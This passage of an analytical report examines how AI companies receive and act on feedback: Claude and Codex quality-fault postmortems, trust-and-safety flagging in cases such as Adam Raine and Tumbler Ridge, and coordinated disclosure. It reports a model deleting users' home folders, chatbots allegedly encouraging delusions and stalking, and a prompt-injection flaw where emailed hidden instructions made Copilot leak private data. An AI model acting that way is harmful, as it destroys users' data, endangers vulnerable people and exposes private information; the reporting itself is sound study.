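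A better forum might not have prevented the trouble in February. The Indian test used earlier models, and Mollman could not confirm that the replies Gupta posted were genuine. Gupta had also been swearing at the chatbot and threatening it, which makes a complaint easier to dismiss. But Microsoft's first response in February was to limit the length of conversations, because long ones seemed to confuse the model. Microsoft could have tried this simple change in November if the right team had read the thread and drawn the same conclusion.

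At other companies, the people who read complaints understood the product well and blamed the user. In November 2025, Eom, Renner and Chinn interviewed 20 long-term users of AI companions, chatbots with which people form friendships or romantic relationships (*Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, 2026). A few had tried to report bad experiences to a company and said it blamed them or didn't respond.

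The most detailed account came from a person whose companion on the app Nomi.AI kept raising an unwanted sexual theme. The user tried customer support and every remedy other users had suggested, then deleted the companion after two or three weeks. This user said that when people raised such problems on the forums, the lead developer told them they must have said something to prompt the behaviour, and that staff deleted critical posts and blocked people who asked questions in good faith. Another participant left Nomi.AI because its developers became confrontational with people who posted problems. A third wrote to Replika, a different companion app, and got what they called a "wall of legalese" from a moderator who suggested that they had probably tried to get around the app's restrictions. A fourth had filed a disability discrimination complaint with OpenAI over how ChatGPT handled emotional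 conversations and had heard nothing for more than a month.

The researchers recruited through Reddit communities devoted to AI companions and accepted participants' accounts without checking them with the companies. The interviews show that some complaints end this way, but not how many. The developers' explanation could be right, because a chatbot's replies do depend on what the user has written, sometimes weeks earlier. Only someone who reads the conversation can tell whether the user prompted the behaviour. A developer who assumes the answer without reading the conversation misreads the report, and other users who see the reply learn that reporting is pointless.

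Support staff can also miss a problem by mistaking it for a familiar one. One person told the FTC that ChatGPT framed its answers to hook the reader emotionally, and said that OpenAI's support team had attributed this to ordinary hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. Whether or not the accusation was fair, it was about emotional influence, and a support agent who files it as a factual error sends it to staff who will check only whether the answers were accurate.

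### Telling a fault from ordinary grumbling

Users of every major chatbot regularly complain that it has become stupid. In August 2024, such complaints about Claude spread on Reddit. Anthropic investigated, found no widespread problem and said it had changed neither the model nor the software that runs it. The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not* notes that Anthropic had denied similar complaints that April. Users may be noticing random variation in the model's answers, or giving it harder tasks. An engineer who has investigated several false alarms has some reason to doubt the next one, as did the control room operator who had learned to expect a false alarm from his tank every month.

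Typical complaints do not help engineers much because they don't identify what to test. In a post on OpenAI's forum titled *Codex is rapidly degrading*, a user of the company's programming tool writes that it can no longer connect a web page to a working program without causing bugs that take half a day to fix. The user suspects that OpenAI has restricted the older models to push customers towards newer ones, and concludes that the company does not care about feedback.

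Complaint counts can help where individual complaints do not, but only if the company counts them in the right groups. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 sessions a day. Normally about 1,000 of them lead to a complaint, varying by about 100 from day to day. A new fault then damages 8,000 sessions, and one in 100 of those leads to an extra complaint. The fault adds 80 complaints, raising the expected total to 1,080. About one in five normal days has at least that many, so nobody watching the total would notice the fault.

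Now suppose that all 8,000 damaged sessions come from one version of the mobile app, which accounts for 10,000 sessions a day. Complaints from users of that version would rise from the usual 10 or so a day to about 90. Chance alone would move the daily count by only 3 or so, so the fault would be obvious on the first day.

| Sessions counted | Normal complaints per day | Usual variation | Complaints with the fault |
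|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 | 1,000 | about 100 | about 1,080 |
| The 10,000 of the affected type | about 10 | about 3 | about 90 |

Waiting also helps, but slowly. Over a week the fault adds 560 complaints, while the weekly total normally varies by about 265 if each day is independent of the last. Even then, the increase would be easy to mistake for the effect of a price rise or a bad news story, either of which can raise complaints for days.

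To use the smaller group, the company has to record the app version with every complaint, but it does not know beforehand that the version matters. The cause might be a server, a language, a setting or a combination. If the company divides its sessions into 100 groups of 10,000 and investigates whenever a group produces 25 complaints in a day, chance will cause fewer than two false alarms a year. If it checks 10,000 overlapping groups of that size, chance will cause about one every two days. More detailed records make faults easier to find but also lead to more false alarms.

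### Claude's three faults in August and September 2025

A year after the false alarm of August 2024, Claude's users complained again, this time correctly. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* reports that some people online still blamed the users, suggesting that their conversations had become too long or their code too complicated. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three separate faults that overlapped in time in the systems that run its models.

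| Fault | Began | Anthropic's fix | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | From 4 September, complete by 18 September | Worse answers from the Sonnet 4 model |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | 28 August for Opus models, 2 September for Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, errors in code |
| The likeliest word went missing | 25–26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | A prompt could work once and fail the next time |

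The routing fault at first sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for much longer documents. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread work between servers sent many more requests there. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server, so users who had one request misrouted were likely to have later ones misrouted too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

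The missing-word fault was the hardest to diagnose. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and other software picks one of the most likely. Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to find the most likely ones, but on some Google-made chips it occasionally missed the top candidate. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a related problem, which happened to hide this fault. They removed the workaround in late August 2025, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. Whether the fault then appeared depended on unrelated details, including whether engineers had switched on debugging tools.

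The three faults affected different models on different machines at different rates, so users' reports contradicted one another. The routing fault affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests to Claude through Google's cloud service, so customers there could truthfully answer others' complaints by saying that Claude was working well.

Anthropic's own tests did not show the decline that users described. The company explains that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final answer can miss it. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback. In Dekker's terms, the evidence was available inside the company but the engineers could not observe it. The rules protect people who tell Claude about their health or their employer's business, and Anthropic did not propose to drop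 them. It promised tools that would help engineers investigate reports without weakening users' privacy.

The company also had no clear way to connect reports with recent changes to its systems. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the same day as the change that spread the routing fault, but engineers did not immediately link the two. A list of that day's changes beside the complaint count would have given them some idea where to look, though if there were many changes, they would still have had to work out which one mattered.

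The routing fault lasted 30 days before the first fix. For the first 24 days, the feedback was largely missing. The tests could not detect the fault, and it affected 0.8% of traffic, the same share as in the calculation above, where the extra complaints are too few to stand out in the total. After 29 August, there were enough complaints to notice. At 16% of traffic, the same calculation gives 1,600 extra complaints a day. The remaining delay came from finding the cause.

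Anthropic had caught one problem much sooner. *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (Willison, 2025) quotes a notice in which the company said it had reversed an update that made Opus 4.1 worse for 56.5 hours from 25 August. The dates match those of the corrupted output, which continued in Sonnet 4 for another five days. If it was the same fault, Anthropic fixed one model and left another broken, as the pharmacy chain did when it corrected the English prompt and forgot the Spanish one.

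In the status notice *Model output quality* (2025), posted while it was still investigating, Anthropic thanked users for "detailed community reports" that had helped it find the faults. It promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the systems that customers use. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a reader, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks on each part of a program. Hearn's criticism suggests that ordinary software testing might have caught the missing-word fault before any user reported it.

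### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic published another postmortem about complaints that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in its products:

- On 4 March, the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before answering, from high to medium. It reversed the change on 7 April.
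- On 26 March, it released a change that was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program went on clearing it at every later turn. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to the system prompt that limited most final replies to 100 words and the text between actions to 25. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

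Anthropic had lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort deliberately. Users had complained that the program sometimes thought for so long that it seemed frozen, and the company's tests suggested that medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable. When users then complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, Anthropic first made the setting easier to find so that people could raise it, but most kept the default. After more complaints, the company restored the old default, 34 days after changing it, and called the original decision the wrong tradeoff. Anthropic had received the complaints and understood at least part of their meaning, but it took longer to accept that they outweighed the gain in speed.

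The reasoning bug was much harder to see from inside the company. It made Claude forget why it had taken earlier steps, so Claude repeated itself and chose odd tools. It also made each request use up more of a customer's allowance, which Anthropic believes caused separate complaints about usage limits. A support team could easily have treated the complaints about forgetfulness and usage limits as unrelated problems.

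Anthropic's staff use Claude Code constantly and gave plenty of feedback, but much of it was about a slightly different product, because many of them had a version for testing new features. An experiment with message queuing that ran only inside the company made the bug difficult to reproduce. An unrelated change in how the program displayed the model's reasoning also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the version that customers had. The bug had already passed human and automated reviews, as well as several kinds of automated test. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

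The word limit had also passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers found the damage only when they removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. They reversed the change after four days.

As in 2025, overlapping problems caused confusion. Someone following the complaints as a single stream would have seen one long, uneven decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, when it could not yet distinguish the reports from normal variation. The lower effort setting and the reasoning bug were both active for twelve days. Then, at least for users who had installed the latest version, neither was active for almost a week before the word limit was introduced.

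The tests that Anthropic promised in September 2025 would probably not have helped much, because they were for the servers that run the models, and those worked properly this time. The new faults were in Claude Code's settings, its handling of past reasoning and its prompt. The company now promises to run a broad set of tests for every change to the system prompt and to have more of its staff use the exact public version. Having more staff use that version would not have been enough by itself, because the bug did not show up in tests of it. Anthropic also plans to release risky changes gradually, which may be more useful because it creates the small group from the earlier calculation. The company can then compare complaints from users who have the change with complaints from those who do not.

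Another safeguard, code review by a model, might not need complaints. Anthropic gave its newer model, Opus 4.7, the faulty code and the related code needed for context, and it found the bug, which Opus 4.6 did not. But this review took place after the incident, when reviewers knew there was a bug to find, and Anthropic does not report how many false warnings Opus 4.7 would raise on ordinary code.

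Anthropic says users made the repair possible by using the /feedback command or posting examples that its engineers could reproduce. Both postmortems are the company's own accounts, so outsiders cannot check how it handled particular reports. But the company admits that its tests and staff missed faults that customers noticed, and this admission is easier to believe because it is unflattering.

### Reports that an engineer can reproduce

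OpenAI had a similar experience with its programming tool, Codex. In the weeks around the launch of a new model on 15 September 2025, more and more users complained publicly that Codex was getting worse. According to *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), neither staff use nor the main product figures showed a problem, but the company assigned some of its best engineers to investigate full time. It also expanded the /feedback command so that users could mark a report as a bug, a good result, a bad result or something else, and add details in their own words.

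The investigation ended on 31 October without finding a single large cause. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by a user who writes as johnzfitch, describes a fault that the investigation missed. On 1 October, OpenAI had released a version of Codex with a new security step that ran every time the program started. On 8 January 2026, the user reported the problem on the project's public bug tracker, with its cause, a way to reproduce it and measurements of its effect. OpenAI's fix is dated the next day. The fault had been in the product for about 100 days, nearly all of them before anyone gave the company a report it could test. Few customers have the skill or patience to do most of the engineers' work, as this user did.

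A specific description can make even a few complaints useful. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated what it called "a handful of reports" that its GPT-5.6 model had unexpectedly deleted files. In most cases, according to a statement by the company's Thibault Sottiaux (reproduced in Willison, 2026), the user had given Codex full access to the computer without the usual protections, and the model mistakenly deleted the user's home folder while trying to set up a temporary one. So few reports would not stand out in a count of complaints. But a missing folder is easier to recognise than an apparent decline in the quality of answers, and harder to attribute to the user's mood.

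Users can help check a fix only if they know what was fixed and when. In a 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, a reply thanked users for their reports and announced that the company had recently released a fix. One user, who had seen no new version of the program, asked when the fix was released and whether OpenAI had changed something on its servers. Another wrote that Codex was still getting stuck. Without a date or a description of the fault, neither could tell whether the fix had failed or they had found a different problem.

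## Signs that a user or someone else is in danger

People who are suicidal, losing touch with reality or planning an attack rarely complain to the company, and they may like the chatbot's answers. The evidence is in their conversations, so the company's trust and safety team has to look for it there. The team starts with software because people cannot read everything that hundreds of millions of users write.

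### From a flag to a decision

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles worrying ChatGPT conversations. Automated systems first flag a conversation or an account for a person to check. OpenAI uses classifiers, which estimate how likely a message or image is to belong to a category such as violence or self-harm, along with language models that reason about the text, lists of blocked terms, and hash matching, which recognises copies of known files.

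A trained reviewer reads the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find that the user broke the rules, or escalate the case. A small share of cases goes to a deeper investigation, in which staff use structured criteria to rate the risk of real violence. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

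A company can then warn the user, close the account, tell the police or change the product. When OpenAI bans someone, it also tries to close their other accounts, and it considers appeals. It notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may get an alert about signs of acute distress, but they do not see the conversation.

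OpenAI treats threats to other people differently from suicidal thoughts. In August 2025 it disclosed that it sent the conversations of users planning to harm others to "specialized pipelines", where a small team could ban the users or alert the police (Al-Sibai, Futurism). Axios' *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide* (2025) reported that the company did not refer conversations about self-harm to the police. The chatbot would give crisis-line numbers to an adult who talked about suicide, but OpenAI had described no way for anyone outside the conversation to find out. In April 2026 it said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact who could be told.

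### The account loop and the product loop

The same flag starts two feedback loops. In the account loop, the company learns that a user may be dangerous or in danger and acts on that user's account. In the product loop, it learns how the chatbot replied, checks whether other users are getting similar replies, and tells the people who can change the model.

A reviewer can complete the account loop without starting the product loop. Suppose a reviewer reads 50 flagged conversations, bans three users and dismisses the other 47 flags. In ten of the 50, the chatbot had encouraged a frightening belief or plan. If the review form records only whether the user broke the rules, the reviewer can close every case correctly and nobody will count those ten conversations. The product loop needs a field on the form for the chatbot's behaviour, someone to add up the records, and a model-training team that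 has to respond to the totals.

The account loop seems to have worked in a Florida case described in IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese news story based on USA Today's reporting. In March 2026 a 25-year-old man began telling ChatGPT about a breakup, and his messages turned into threats to rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. In May federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of his messages. Officers checked on the woman, who had saved screenshots of his harassment, and arrested him. In August he pleaded guilty to three felony charges and received eight years' probation.

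The file the officers received contained only the man's messages, not ChatGPT's replies. The messages were enough to find the woman and make an arrest, but they did not show whether the chatbot had calmed the man or encouraged him. OpenAI had the replies, but the news story does not mention anyone there examining them.

### The emails of March 2025

OpenAI's leaders received one of their first signs of trouble by email, not from a classifier. In March 2025, Sam Altman and other executives received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Altman forwarded the messages to a few senior staff and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, said this put the new behaviour "on our radar".

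The emails had skipped intake and triage and gone straight to the executives, who had the most authority. But the executives could not tell from them how common the problem was. Twenty such emails might come from the only 20 people affected, or from 20 of 100,000 people affected.

The company's investigators could not supply that number. They were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law requires, child exploitation material. Nobody was yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, even though the conversations were on OpenAI's servers. All three of the investigators' subjects involve users misusing the product. ChatGPT had told an accountant in New York that he was living in a simulated reality, but he was breaking no rule, so a search for misuse would have missed him.

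OpenAI had warnings about vulnerable users before it launched ChatGPT. In 2020 the companion app Replika was running on an OpenAI model, and some distressed users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the model with questions about eating disorders and suicide and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Her colleagues disagreed about what to do, and some argued that adults should be free to choose. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI prohibited developers from using its models for adult content. These decisions dealt with one customer and one type of content, and OpenAI still had no regular measure of distress among users.

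OpenAI eventually built a process for using feedback to change its product. Besides the emails, it had users' complaints about the April 2025 update and the results of a joint study with MIT, which surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this may be because lonely or unwell people use chatbots more. In June the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, told colleagues about his team's work for vulnerable users. GPT-5, released in August, pushed back against delusions, and an October update made it better at detecting distress. GPT-5 came about five months after the emails, so most of this feedback was also delayed.

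After GPT-5's release, Heidecke's team at OpenAI finally analysed a sample of conversations. It found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, and signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. There is no matching count from the spring, so these figures can't show whether GPT-5 reduced the problems. They also include people who would have been ill without a chatbot. Some mental health professionals think OpenAI is understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking.

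Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found that GPT-5 detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o and gave more specific advice, but missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. OpenAI says it has since improved detection of these patterns. By late 2025, the company was also searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries had by then found nearly 50 people who had a mental health crisis while talking with ChatGPT. Of these, nine went to hospital and three died.

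### Adam Raine's messages

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, was one of those who died. He killed himself on 11 April 2025 after months of discussing suicide with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August, and their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) makes detailed allegations about the automated flags. No court has tested them.

According to the Raines, OpenAI's monitoring gave every message and image a probability score in real time. It flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with a score above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. His last photograph, which showed what he was about to use, scored 0%. The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation with him, although ChatGPT refused requests for copyrighted text such as song lyrics.

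If the figures are right, the weekly count was a much better warning than the score of any single message. A rule that sent an account to a reviewer after ten flags in a week would not have selected Adam's in December but would have by April, without relying on the last photograph. In its 2026 description of its safeguards, OpenAI likewise says that a message may seem harmless alone but worrying as part of a pattern.

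The diagnosis depends on how the Raines' lawyers obtained these scores, which their account of the flags does not explain. OpenAI offers its Moderation API, the tool that produces such scores, to outside developers, so someone could have run Adam's messages through it after his death. The feedback was filtered if OpenAI calculated the scores at the time but no rule passed them to a person, and missing if nobody calculated them until later. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that OpenAI was not yet searching for self-harm, but this is compatible with either case, because a program can produce scores that nobody reads.

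The Raines allege that OpenAI had the means to intervene but chose not to use them for suicide and self-harm. They also allege that it loosened its rules on these subjects twice, in May 2024 and February 2025, to keep people talking.

OpenAI answered in November 2025, denying that ChatGPT caused the death and arguing that Adam had misused it (NBC News, *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, 2025). It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had tried to get around its safeguards. It also blamed the "failure of others to respond to his obvious signs of distress". Claims Journal (2025) adds that, according to the filing, Adam had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he started using it.

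NBC News reports no reply from OpenAI to the allegations about the flags. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats, and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. The transcripts would show what Adam and the chatbot wrote, but not what the monitoring software recorded or whether an employee looked at it.

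Both sides' numbers could be correct. ChatGPT could have recommended help 100 times while hundreds of flags accumulated, and nobody else would have learned from the recommendations or the unread flags that Adam was in danger. OpenAI's complaint that others did not respond is also weaker if, as the Raines allege, ChatGPT advised Adam not to confide in his mother.

There is some evidence about the product loop. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It said it had learned this "over time", so someone there had noticed the weakness, although the statement gives no date. The Raines also cite the system card for GPT-5, which is OpenAI's report on its tests of that model. They say GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time, and 73.5% in conversations with several turns. They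 infer that OpenAI had tested almost entirely with single questions before GPT-5. If so, executives who read the test results would have believed the problem was solved.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. According to one of the later lawsuits, the flag was for "gun violence activity and planning". About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the Canadian police, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The company banned the account but did not contact the police.

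On 10 February 2026, according to the authorities, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and a member of staff at the local secondary school, injured more than 20 other people and killed herself. Two weeks later, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Canadian ministers that the company had decided not to tell the police because reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for doing so (O'Leary, 2026).

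For the police, this was filtered feedback, because OpenAI had the signal but a rule kept it inside the company. The word "imminent" in that rule might alone have prevented a report, since the attack came eight months after the flag. A reviewer in June could therefore have applied the rule correctly and still reported nothing.

The ban also made OpenAI lose track of the user. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which the company's system for recognising banned users did not detect. OpenAI found the account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. Closing an account removes the chatbot's help for a while, but a determined person can return, and the staff who knew their history will no longer be reading their conversations.

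*B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) reports that British Columbia's government sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". The RCMP is Canada's national police force. It is uncertain whether a call would have worked. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026) notes that local officers already knew Van Rootselaar was unstable, because they had been called to her family's home after she started a fire. She had also posted about guns on Reddit and made a game simulating a mass shooting on Roblox, a platform popular with children. A report from OpenAI might have led officers to connect these facts, or they might have treated it as one more report about someone they knew.

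### Who decided not to call the police

Accounts of the staff debate differ even when they rely on the same newspaper. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that the employees themselves decided against a referral. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) reports that some employees recommended a referral and company leaders overruled them.

Thirty lawsuits filed in September 2026 by people present at the shooting go further. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that they allege OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the RCMP, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled them. One complaint alleges "on information and belief" that Chris Lehane, who leads that team, or someone under him made the decision, and that Altman ratified it. The legal phrase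 means that the plaintiffs believe this but do not know it first-hand.

Kwon replied that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had taken part in the decision or had investigators reporting to him. Kwon said the investigators and the legal department report to him and that political and public relations considerations play no role. In the statement Bond quotes, Kwon does not say whether the investigators recommended a referral.

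The cause of the failure depends on whose account is right. If the reviewers judged in good faith that the conversations fell short of the threshold, either the rule filtered out the warning or they misread it. If senior people accepted that the threat was credible and kept quiet to protect the company's image, they knowingly failed to act, and a looser rule would not prevent a repeat. The recommendation, if there was one, and the reply to it would probably show which happened. Outsiders cannot even check whether the conversations met the threshold. British Columbia's attorney general says OpenAI refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

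### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary disclosed in the letter to the ministers that OpenAI had already made its referral criteria more flexible. A user may now qualify for referral without having discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Someone planning violence has no reason to tell a chatbot all three, so the change addresses a weakness in the old criteria. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

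According to Global News, OpenAI had begun improving the criteria "several months" before the letter. If the new criteria took effect before 10 February, the old case may have stayed closed for weeks or months while OpenAI's own policy called for a referral. OpenAI could have found the case by applying the new criteria to past bans. The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, later asked the company to do this for a year of flagged messages, and that he said Altman told him a reassessment was under way.

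Most of O'Leary's promises concerned the account loop: better referral criteria, a direct contact with the Canadian police, stronger detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the classifiers' thresholds. One promise about the product was that ChatGPT would do more to calm users in distress and direct them to local help.

On 30 October 2026, 16 months after the flag, OpenAI announced that it would limit the detail ChatGPT gives about past mass attacks, including the weapons used and how the attackers got them. These limits apply to users of all ages (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). OpenAI also planned to make ChatGPT answer more cautiously when a user's recent chats show warning signs, and to add ways to intervene when a conversation becomes fixated on violence (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*). Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI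 made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that ChatGPT may end such conversations.

The family of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom Van Rootselaar shot, had alleged in March that ChatGPT gave the attacker information about weapons and earlier mass killings. The October limits apply to the same subjects, which suggests that lessons from the case eventually reached, by some route, the people who shape the model's answers. It is not known whether anyone asked in June 2025 how ChatGPT had replied to Van Rootselaar.

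In another lawsuit, a woman alleges that ChatGPT fed her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him stalk her. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, she also alleges that OpenAI's automated system flagged him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" in August 2025 and deactivated his account. In April 2026, a judge ordered that the account stay blocked. The woman's side said in a statement that OpenAI had refused for months to do this. If the allegations are true, the failure came after the software detected the danger, as it did at Tumbler Ridge.

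### What a lower threshold costs

Besides attackers, a lower threshold catches novelists, history students, people frightened by the news, and angry people who will not attack anyone. These people far outnumber attackers. After a death, however, the flag that preceded it makes a lower threshold seem obviously right.

Suppose ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users and one in a million of them, or 800 people, is planning serious violence. The Raines' lawyers cite OpenAI documentation that puts the accuracy of its self-harm detection at up to 99.8%. High accuracy would not show that a classifier can find the 800, because one that never flagged anybody would be right about 99.9999% of all users. The numbers that matter are the share of planners a classifier catches and the share of everyone else it flags by mistake. The table uses invented rates for three thresholds, and assumes that a review takes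 five minutes and a reviewer reads for 35 hours a week.

| Threshold | Planners caught | Other users flagged | Harmless people flagged per planner | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 400 (50%) | 16,000 (0.002%) | 40 | about 40 |
| Medium | 640 (80%) | 160,000 (0.02%) | 250 | about 380 |
| Low | 760 (95%) | 1,600,000 (0.2%) | about 2,100 | about 3,800 |

Each time the threshold is lowered, more harmless people are flagged for every additional planner caught. Lowering it from high to medium catches another 240 planners and flags another 144,000 harmless people, or 600 for each additional planner. Lowering it from medium to low catches only 120 more planners and flags another 12,000 harmless people for each. The real rates could be better or worse, but as long as planners are this rare, most flags will be wrong.

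If a company lowers the threshold without hiring more reviewers, its reviewers have to work faster. With 380 reviewers at the low threshold, each case would get 30 seconds. Reviewers who see about 2,000 harmless conversations for every dangerous one would also come to expect harmless ones, and might dismiss a dangerous one.

If reviewers wrongly refer one harmless person in 1,000 to the police, the high threshold produces 16 mistaken referrals a week and the low one 1,600. Each could bring armed officers to the home of someone who was writing a thriller or having a bad night. OpenAI said it made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or about 15 a week. Rijo points out that the company gave no baseline for comparison. The total also doesn't show how many referrals were justified, or how many dangerous people the company missed. OpenAI plans to start publishing regular reports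 in early 2027.

When a reviewer reads a flagged conversation, the user loses some privacy, even if the reviewer dismisses the flag at once. Al-Sibai describes users' anger when they learned in August 2025 that OpenAI scanned their chats and might call the police. People who expect this may stop telling a chatbot about violent or suicidal thoughts. The company would then get fewer warnings, and the chatbot could not suggest help to users who might have accepted it. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, Sharon Polsky, president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, questioned how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state".

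Users also can't know what will trigger a report if the company doesn't publish its threshold. Anthropic reported two Claude conversations to the police within six weeks in late 2026, and Brinsa (2026) criticises it in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* for publishing no threshold for either report. But if a company published exact criteria, someone planning an attack could avoid meeting them.

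The arithmetic is different for distress because it is much more common. If 560,000 users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and a classifier catches nearly all of them while wrongly flagging 0.2% of everyone else, about one flag in four is right. But there would be more than two million flags. Even with a perfect classifier, someone would have to assess 560,000 people. Few of them need the police, and a ban could take away something they depend on. The account loop can help the small number in immediate danger. Most of the others will never reach a reviewer, so their safety depends on how the model replies to them.

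## Disclosures by outside researchers

An outside researcher can test how a chatbot replies to people in danger, or whether a stranger can take control of an AI agent, without waiting for anyone to get hurt. AI companies have adopted parts of the established process researchers use to report flaws in ordinary software, mostly for flaws that resemble ordinary software flaws.

### From a private report to publication

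In coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a security flaw reports it privately to the company responsible. The company acknowledges the report, reproduces the flaw and fixes it. The researcher publishes the findings once the fix is out or an agreed deadline has passed. The private period protects customers from criminals who would otherwise learn of the flaw before the fix, and the deadline discourages the company from delaying the fix. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the deadline for flaws that Anthropic finds in other organisations' software from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, because AI has changed how people discover flaws.

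Companies invite reports by publishing a disclosure policy, whose scope is the list of products and types of flaw it covers. A bug bounty also pays for valid reports. A safe harbor is a promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules. When a flaw affects several companies, a coordinator can contact all of them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has done this since 1988.

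### Five months to fix Microsoft Copilot

In 2025, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs, went through the whole disclosure process. Aim Security, a start-up, found that an attacker could email a user hidden instructions that could make Copilot leak private information, even if the user clicked on nothing. The dates come from Goldman (2025), *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

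| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Aim finds the flaw and reports it to Microsoft's security response centre |
| April | Microsoft attempts a fix |
| May | Microsoft finds further problems and completes the patch |
| 11 June | Aim publishes its findings |

The response centre told Aim that the discovery was groundbreaking, though Goldman does not date this reply. Aim's co-founder, Adir Gruss, thought five months was very long for such a repair. He said Microsoft had needed time to involve the right teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them. Intake had therefore worked, and much of the delay came from escalating the report within Microsoft. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers, so the delay exposed people to a risk but caused no known harm.

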